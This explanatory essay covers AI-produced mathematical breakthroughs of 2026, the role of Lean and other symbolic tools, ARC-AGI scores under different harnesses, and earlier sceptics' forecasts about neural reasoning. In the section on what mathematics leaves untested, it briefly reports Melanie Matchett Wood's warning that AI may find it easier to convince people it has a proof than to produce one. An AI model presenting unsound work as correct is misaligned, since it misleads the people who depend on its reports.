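| First | u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy) |
| Second | y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy) |
| Third | 2x − 3x²y − x³z |

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this by hand. For the second point, u is −1/2, and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

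Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Its three formulas have degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a search would have 360 numbers to adjust. The determinant could have degree 18, so about 1,300 of its coefficients have to cancel at once.

Tao also describes an idea that makes the map less mysterious. The product of a linear expression and a quadratic one is a cubic. Three different pairs produce the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear one, with the other two forming the quadratic. But if the cubic changes very slightly, its roots also move only slightly, and we can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor. Nearby pairs therefore have different products, even though distant pairs can have the same one. The space of pairs has too many dimensions,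 so the construction uses only a three-dimensional slice of it. A polynomial change of coordinates turns one type of slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that this works but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work that led to the counterexample. They checked the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean the same day. People then worked out the geometric explanation. The conjecture is still open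 in two dimensions.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post written a couple of days later, includes some evidence that the model did not retrieve the counterexample from its training data. Its author asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that nobody had found one. That may have been a different model, but its answer suggests that the text available for training indicated that no counterexample was known.

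### Why the permanent is hard to compute

The third problem is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. To compute the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply the chosen numbers. You do this for every possible choice and add up the products. To compute the *determinant*, you subtract half of the products instead of adding them. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that the table with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 and 7, 8, 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

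A table with 20 rows has over two quintillion such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes roughly twice as much work with each extra row. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists. Theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the formulas that are quick to compute with additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

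For more than forty years, nobody could prove that a table with m rows needs more than about m² log m operations, according to Ifeng's *After the Riemann Hypothesis, the Algebraic P ≠ NP Is Proved* (2026). The table has m² entries, so this bound is hardly more than the number of operations needed to read each one.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture by an internal Claude model, and OpenAI released one by its own AI later that day. Claude's proof shows that a table with n rows needs at least

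2^(k(log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant k. By comparison, any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰, equals 2^(c log n) for some c. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log n, the permanent eventually needs more operations than any fixed power of n allows. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both bounds are far below the cost of the best known method, so the true cost remains unknown.

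Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, outlines Claude's argument in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The argument adapts a tool from the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with a rank argument and the other by *diagonalisation*. Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. For any given list, he constructed a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation lets both proofs get around a known barrier that blocks many similar arguments.

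Lean has checked a version of each proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. People also supplied the question and the framework for stating it, Valiant's complexity classes.

The result does not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. An ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, which may allow shortcuts that addition and multiplication do not. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ rose only from 95 to 96 percent.

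### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days before that, Alpöge had announced in a note that internal Claude models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by supposing that each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected on that basis by little more than the square root of n. Up to a million, for example, we would expect about 78,630 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

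The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to extract ideas from it that they can explain to one another. For now, it therefore adds less to human understanding than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which the companion paper explains in a few pages. AI had already proved a weaker form of the hypothesis that has most of the same consequences for number theory.

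### How many problems have fallen

Four famous results could be lucky exceptions. To measure the wider trend, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

The ranking's advantage is that nobody chose the problems to suit AI. But mentions measure fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance. A problem with a catchy name in a large field will rank above an equally deep one that few people write about. Some problems are also closely related, so one breakthrough can account for several entries. The count also includes results by people with heavy AI assistance, so it measures what mathematicians achieved with AI rather than what models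 did alone.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This share matters because luck could play a larger part in finding counterexamples, since a computer might try many constructions until one works. For that reason Tim Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, was relieved to learn that the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture, after first mishearing that it had proved it. His suspicion was reasonable at the time, and the Jacobian result seemed to fit it, but djbinder's later figures do not.

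In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood warned that a single success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. A large release by OpenAI in October gives some idea. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counted 63 percent of these results as full solutions, which is about 6 percent of the problems posed. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Solving that many major open problems would be unheard of for a person, but the model still failed on the great majority.

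### Do the models only recombine known techniques?

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that the models only combined methods that people had invented. There is good evidence that they did combine such methods. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the unit distance proof to earlier papers, and say that the new step was to let the number systems grow without limit. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's October proofs, on problems he thought could hardly be further apart.

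The clearest example involves elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's *rank* is the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate infinitely many others. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, but used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow forever, and a better search with the same technique is unlikely to settle the question.

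But mathematicians use old methods too. Elkies and others had set their own records with the same technique, and Sauer mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that mathematicians search for proofs by intuition, built up from experience with similar problems, rather than by mechanically following rules, and turn the result into formal steps afterwards. On that account, recognising patterns is part of mathematical reasoning in people as well as machines.

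Since Fodor and Pylyshyn, critics had doubted that neural networks could reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. If the models solve famous problems by recombining known techniques, as the objection goes, they are doing this at least some of the time. Choosing which techniques to combine can also be most of the difficulty. Number theorists had known the Golod–Shafarevich theorem for decades, but none had used it to answer Erdős's question.

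Gowers proposes measuring how much new thought a proof needs by the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, he suggests the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample", then "generalise the best known construction", then a suggestion to try number systems of increasing complexity. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer list, because it brought in several surprising ideas. Wood similarly believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's solution.

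The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are harder to explain away. Diagonalisation is old and Strassen's tool was available, but specialists had worked on the problem since the 1970s, and one major programme had attacked it with quite different mathematics. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026, *Two Major AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day*). Nobody has estimated how many hints an expert would have needed.

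People may still be better at inventing whole new theories. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes the P versus NP problem needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. His view carries weight because he has studied the problem for decades. But he also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years. No person has solved P versus NP either, so it isn't yet evidence of a difference between human and machine mathematicians.

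### What mathematics leaves untested

Mathematics suits these models unusually well because a proof can be checked. If a model fails on nine problems out of ten, a careful reader or a proof checker can discard the failures, and the remaining proof is as good as one from a model that never makes mistakes. Without such a check, somebody has to work out which of the ten answers to trust. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and the danger is greater in fields where an error can go unnoticed for years.

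The problems were also precisely stated and could be solved without experiment or observation. Doctors and engineers, by contrast, often have to decide first which facts are reliable and what the question is. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a long argument coherent will also help in biology, physics and engineering. That is plausible, but a proof about points in the plane does not test whether a model can notice a wrong measurement.

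These results also show little about choosing what to work on. People had posed all of the famous problems, and decades of failed attempts had marked them as worth solving. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking questions, formulating definitions and building theories, but those skills are harder to score. A laboratory that has to pick one of ten research projects can't test its choice with a proof checker, and if it picks badly, it may never find out what the other nine would have produced.

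## How much of the success is due to symbolic tools?

Many of the proofs of 2026 used Lean, and many language models now run programs while they work. Their success may therefore be partly due to symbolic software. How much depends on what the software does while the model solves the problem.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What symbolic software does | Example | Who deserves credit for the reasoning |
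|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Nothing | Google DeepMind's 2025 Olympiad system | The network |
| Running code | Carries out programs that the network writes | "The Duck", a puzzle-solving system by Tufa Labs | The network for the method, the computer for carrying it out |
| Guided search | Tests or derives steps during the search | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry | Both |
| Later checking | Verifies a finished proof | The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | The network |

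Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers below a million that are divisible by neither 3 nor 7, and it writes a short program to test each number. The network has understood the question and chosen a method, but the computer has done a million tests that the network might have got wrong.

In guided search, symbolic software affects which ideas the system pursues. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean. Its network proposed a step, and Lean either rejected it or showed what remained to be proved. A search program then chose which unfinished proof to extend. AlphaGeometry, from the same company, left most of the deduction to a symbolic engine, which derived everything it could from the known facts about a diagram. When the engine got stuck, a language model suggested adding a point or line.

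A checker run only on the finished proof makes us more confident that the proof is correct, but it doesn't help the model find it. If the model uses the checker's error messages to try again, the checker is also helping with the search.

### What the mathematical results used

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, a DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard by reasoning in ordinary language throughout. Andrew Lampinen, who studies reasoning in people and language models, argues in Infinite Faculty that removing the strict symbolic structure improved the results. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the 2025 system also used a newer model and faced different problems. But the 2025 result does show that a network could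 reach gold-medal standard without Lean, the formal language AlphaProof used.

Developers have published less about the methods behind the 2026 results. The clearest case is the unit distance problem. Computer scientist Cal Newport, quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, thought the real technical news was that a chain of thought had been enough, without the intricate software that most earlier systems needed. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also came from a general-purpose model. Lampinen thinks both models probably wrote equations, or even programs, along the way.

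OpenAI's large release in October is harder to classify. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had not explained whether its model wrote each proof in one attempt for Lean to verify or revised it using Lean's feedback. The network would have done all the reasoning in the first case, but Lean would have contributed in the second.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied most heavily on symbolic tools. It used Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics built by at least hundreds of people over several years. Marcus (2026) says in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge also guided the work for months. So although the theorem is far more famous than the unit distance result, its proof is weaker evidence of what a network can do by itself.

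### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Marcus, who argued in 1998 that neural networks fail to learn rules with variables, has long recommended *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs. His reason, given in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025), is that networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, while symbolic systems are good at generalising but weak at learning.

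Marcus calls the recent trend towards neurosymbolic AI a massive vindication. In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had leaked, he published *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He found a 3,167-line component at the centre of the agent, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, and compared it to the symbolic AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because its model was larger. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and any model that runs code as neurosymbolic.

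Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies now see combining the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

Marcus is right that these products contain a lot of symbolic software, and it's probably useful, since Anthropic chose to write it. But the leaked code doesn't show how much of the performance comes from it. A web browser also contains thousands of IF-THEN branches, and nobody thinks they reason about the pages it displays. To measure what the branches in Claude Code contribute, somebody would have to test it with an older model, or test the current model without the branches.

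The same difficulty affects his account of the Riemann proof, which he credits to Alpöge's guidance, Lean and mathlib as well as to Claude. If the proof needed Alpöge, Claude and Lean, the credit cannot be divided among them by percentage. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov, a feat of specialised brute force that had little use elsewhere. His warning that the success may not carry over to other fields is reasonable, since medicine and business have nothing like mathlib. But mathematicians had Lean and mathlib for years without proving the hypothesis, so these tools were not enough on their own.

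### The reply that people use symbols too

Lampinen replies that people also depend on symbols outside their heads. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues used examples to teach people some basic group theory, a branch of algebra. The participants did little better than chance when asked about the general rules. Professional mathematicians make errors too, and the Jacobian conjecture was notorious for its failed proofs. Lampinen argues that such errors would be surprising if human thought ran on a built-in symbol system.

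His alternative goes back to a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart and colleagues. People are good at finding patterns and not especially good at logic, so they write equations down and turn a hard problem into a series of steps that are each easy to see. With practice, they can do some of the steps in their heads. On this view, a network that uses Lean or runs a program is like a mathematician with paper and algebra software. The symbol system is a tool, and the network determines what to write, when to use the tool and what to do with the result.

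The comparison with paper suits a chain of thought very well, because paper stores symbols without changing them, but it suits less well a program that runs a million steps. A pupil who divides two long numbers on a calculator has shown that they knew division was the right operation, but not that they can do long division. The comparison also doesn't fit AlphaGeometry, in which the symbolic engine did most of the deduction and the neural network contributed only when the engine was stuck.

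Marcus and Lampinen are partly answering different questions. Marcus mostly asks how to build reliable AI, and a company that wants correct sums should let its model use a calculator. Lampinen asks what kind of system produces the ideas. Good results from a hybrid can't show that its network is unable to reason, just as using software doesn't show that a mathematician is unable to reason.

### Does writing code make a model more robust?

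If symbolic tools were the main source of reliability, a model should handle altered problems better when it solves them by writing code. Kutakh (2026) tested this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered school problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model either reasoned in words, wrote one program for the whole problem, or wrote and ran code one step at a time.

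| Method | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions | Correct on the original but wrong on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% |

Code was slightly less robust, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The results therefore provide no evidence that code helped on these problems and only weak evidence that it hurt.

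One of the problems shows how a model can go wrong even when it uses code. Mike writes to three pen pals, who each send him two five-page letters a week, and he "responds in kind". At six minutes a page, his 30 pages take three hours. With code written step by step, the model answered six hours on all eight attempts at the original problem, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote. The computer multiplied correctly, but it could not detect that the model had set up the wrong calculation.

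The prompts may have put code at a disadvantage. To get a single program, Kutakh wrote the first line of code, so the model had to start programming before it could reason about the problem in words. Kutakh also removed the explanatory comments from the examples of step-by-step code. In everyday use, a model can reason first and then decide whether a program would help.

The type of alteration also matters. In earlier research that Kutakh describes, Luyu Gao and colleagues put much larger numbers into school math problems. Accuracy fell by about 70 percent when models reasoned in words but by only 14.3 percent when they wrote code. Newer models rarely make mistakes in school arithmetic, so a calculator helps them less. Code should still help with calculations too long for a model to carry out reliably, like the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi.

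### The ARC-AGI puzzles

A better way to measure how much symbolic tools contribute is to give the same puzzles to models with and without them. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced a suitable set in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI). In its first two versions, the solver sees two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, has to find the rule that turns each "before" into its "after", and then applies that rule to a new grid (Case and Danger, 2026, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

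For example, each "before" grid might contain several shapes, and each "after" grid only the largest one, in the colour of the smallest. "Largest" and "smallest" are placeholders, so the solver has to bind them to different shapes each time. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness.

Puzzles in version 2 usually combine two or more rules, and the set leaves out any that a program could solve by brute force. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without training solved each puzzle. Version 3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

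These are some of the models' scores:

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| Version 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% |
| Version 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| Version 3, standard harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Version 3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| Version 3, standard harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
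| Version 3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| Version 3, adapted harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| Version 3, adapted harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when version 3 came out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also reports the 100 percent score.

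### Memory, not symbolic software

The standard harness for version 3 gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Neither harness lets the model run code, so the rise from 0.5 to 79 percent on the standard harness in eight months came from better networks, not from symbolic software working beside them.

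The gap between the two harnesses is due to memory. OpenAI had noticed it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 7.8 percent in the official harness because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the model's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize defended its standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies.

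The difference was largest at low reasoning effort, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98 percent with the adapted one. It could evidently work out the rules, but the standard harness discarded its reasoning between moves, and its brief notes often left out what it would need later. A person working under the same limits would probably play badly too.

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything, either. Its notes contained a shorthand it had invented for the games. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

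Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its surroundings, though he added that the key question is how robust the ability is. The shorthand supports his view that symbols are useful for this kind of problem. But the network wrote the symbols, read them back and worked out what followed without a symbolic program to interpret them, which is some evidence against the need for a separate symbolic component.

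### Adding code

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes results from this harness to the model and its tools together, especially since the human players had no such tools.

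Code seems particularly useful to smaller models. In mid-2026, ARC Prize gave a prize to The Duck, in which a small open model plays the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model that ran on limited hardware without internet access. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, and another copy inspected and revised the results. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tested guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

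The system scored 87.22 percent on version 2 and 75.56 percent on version 3. The version 3 score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness, although the two were tested on different sets of games. Running code may have made up for a weaker network, but Frieder attributes the performance to many design and training choices, not to any single component.

### A symbolic program without a network

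Case and Danger took the opposite approach and built AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces the example grids, on the principle that a compact rule is more likely to be right than a long list of special cases. Its evolutionary search changes promising candidates and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search.

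AlexNot, a purely symbolic program, solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in version 2, so such a program can find some unfamiliar rules. Its score was higher than o3's 3 percent in 2025 but far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8 percent and the 91.25 percent of the best contest entry in 2026. AlexNot's success is also partly due to Case and Danger, who chose the basic ideas and wrote them into the program, whereas a language model has to acquire them in training.

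AlexNot's advantage is its low cost. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035, compared with $0.20 for the winning contest entry of 2025. Small networks can be cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The transformer solved 44 percent of the puzzles in version 1 but only 7 percent in version 2, about half of AlexNot's score.

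Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the increase suggests that AlexNot solved some puzzles that NVARC missed. Case and Danger see the result as evidence for hybrid systems and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

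Hybrids can also save energy. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes one by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used almost a hundred times less energy than the neural alternative. It was designed for one kind of task, but Marcus would prefer a general system that could work out which symbolic parts a problem needs. William Regli, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that designing such a system is like building a "two-headed beast".

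## What did forecasters conclude from the reasoning gap?

For years, sceptics cited neural networks' weak reasoning as grounds to expect slow progress towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Pieced together from several texts, their argument runs:

1. AGI requires explicit reasoning, with concepts and rules that apply to any case.
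2. Neural networks recognise patterns but do not reason in this way.
3. Larger networks and more data will not give them the ability.
4. AGI therefore needs a new idea.
5. Nobody knows when that idea will come, so AGI could be decades away.
6. An AI that takes over AI research needs the same kind of reasoning. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better ones, therefore has to wait for the new idea too.

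The three versions below contain arguments for the earlier steps but omit the sixth, which follows if AI research requires such reasoning.

### Percepts and concepts

In February 2017, the writer Sarah Constantin argued that if AGI arrived within the next hundred years or so, it would be because of a conceptual breakthrough. People can deduce from "all men are mortal" that any particular man is mortal, while a network trained on examples of 999 mortal men can only estimate that the next one is probably mortal.

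A system has to determine what counts as a man before it can reason about all men. Constantin distinguished a *percept*, a cluster of similar data points, from a *concept*, which stays the same when the form of the data changes. Suppose a system learns to recognize men in 64-by-64-pixel pictures. If a new camera produces 128-by-128-pixel pictures, the old cluster no longer applies, but the concept "man" still does.

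She also regarded neural networks as simplified versions of Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements by probabilities. Nobody knew a general way to handle "for all" statements in Bayesian networks, so she concluded that nobody knew how to do it in neural networks either. She acknowledged that the simplification might make the problem easier.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that if nobody knows how to make networks represent objects, training will not produce that ability. Constantin saw that an optimist could expect networks to learn it without anyone understanding how. She doubted they would, partly because larger drug-screening programmes had not necessarily produced more successful drugs.

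The evidence has gone against her on this point. Researchers found attention heads in Llama3-70B that handle variables, which training had produced without anyone designing them. Claude has also helped to prove a "for all" statement, the Riemann hypothesis, though with months of guidance from a mathematician. But language models get a lot of help from text, in which people have already divided the world into men, numbers and so on. Models that start from pixels, as in her example, still make many mistakes about how objects relate to one another.

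### The argument from Python

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered $500,000 for an analysis that substantially changed its forecasts. The fund put the chance of AGI at 20 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. One entry, *My argument against AGI*, came from a forum user called cveres, who thought the chance by 2043 was close to zero.

In the essay, cveres argues that a neural network's success at a task is no evidence of what kind of ability underlies it in people. Optimists had reasoned that because deep learning succeeded where symbolic AI failed, human intelligence must not be symbolic, and that deep learning will go further because it is a better model of the mind. Hinton had called the success of machine translation the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. But cveres points out that neural networks also write grammatical Python, and by the same logic Python would not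 be symbolic, even though explicit rules define its entire grammar. Networks may instead mimic a symbolic system by learning from the many examples it has produced, and cveres expected them to struggle with planning, where examples are scarce.

The best objection in the comments is that the same argument would rule out symbolic thought in brains, which are also masses of neurons, yet people invented Python. Cveres replied that biological neurons differ from artificial ones in many ways. For example, the brain does not use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights. But cveres could not say which difference lets brains think symbolically and prevents artificial networks from doing so, and accepted that artificial networks can represent symbolic computations in principle.

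The Python example refutes Hinton's inference, which removes one reason for optimism but gives no reason to expect failure. If performance shows nothing about mechanism, then a network's lack of built-in symbols also shows little about how well it will perform.

Cveres gave a testable example, writing that deep learning could not "even ask the question" of whether some choice of "true" and "false" values makes a logical formula true. GPT-5 Pro has since solved such puzzles without tools. Gemini 3 Flash has also solved nearly all of La Malfa and colleagues' planning problems by itself.

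### Marcus's wall

Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning* that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". His main reason was a weakness he had found in the 1990s, when his network learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones. He argued that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them.

Marcus illustrated the contrast with an invented word, "schmister," defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who reads that definition can immediately say whether they have any schmisters, but deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. He also cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted distracting sentences into passages and saw the average accuracy of 16 reading systems fall from 75 to 36 percent. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic programs.

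By 2022 the optimists had a new argument, based on OpenAI researchers' finding that language models improved steadily as they received more data. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus replied that the finding was about how well models predicted words, not how much they understood, and that the trend might not last. He thought scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person adding a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time, in which a symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

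Whether this forecast failed depends on what "wall" meant. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, which is still an open question. But the essay also suggested that deep learning was perhaps already close to diminishing returns, and on that reading the forecast was wrong. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to 95.8 percent in November 2026. Truly irrelevant sentences also do little damage to newer models' performance.

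Marcus has a better case on arithmetic. In *Math is hard* (2023), he argued that no amount of training data would make language models truly understand multiplication, and that 70 percent accuracy is great for free throws but terrible for sums. Researchers found that models doing arithmetic use approximate rules, which supports his general point, although models can avoid the problem by writing out their steps or running code.

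### Hurdles or walls

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun replied to Marcus that neural networks had already overcome limits identified by earlier critics. In the 1960s networks could not solve a whole class of functions, but backpropagation removed that limit in the 1980s. Later critics complained that networks needed too many hand-labelled examples, until models such as GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text. Browning and LeCun expected symbolic reasoning to be another such limit.

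They traced the dispute to a disagreement about how people come to use symbols. Marcus belongs to a tradition that considers the ability to manipulate symbols innate and the basis of language and mathematics. A rival tradition regards symbols as a cultural invention, like maps and rituals, that people learn to use. If the rival tradition is right, a network might learn to use symbols too, and we would expect it to be unreliable at first.

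The two sides could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same mistake. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle. Marcus concluded that it had not grasped the structure of the sentence, while Browning and LeCun concluded that it had not finished learning. No test of 2022 models could settle this, but the progress of later models favours Browning and LeCun. However, they also wrote that nobody could build human-like intelligence just by scaling up, so they were not predicting that existing methods would be enough.

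### Did the breakthrough happen?

The first premise is plausible if it means that AGI must be able to reason, but doubtful if it means that engineers must build in the rules. Browning and LeCun say that everyone in deep learning accepts the first reading. The second premise fairly described networks in 2017, when they failed SCAN's "jump" test. It is no longer true of the leading models, although a symbolic program is still more dependable over thousands of steps.

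The third premise is harder to judge because developers also introduced new methods as they scaled. The transformer appeared in June 2017, four months after Constantin's essay. Chains of thought followed in 2022, and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A sceptic could call any of these the missing idea.

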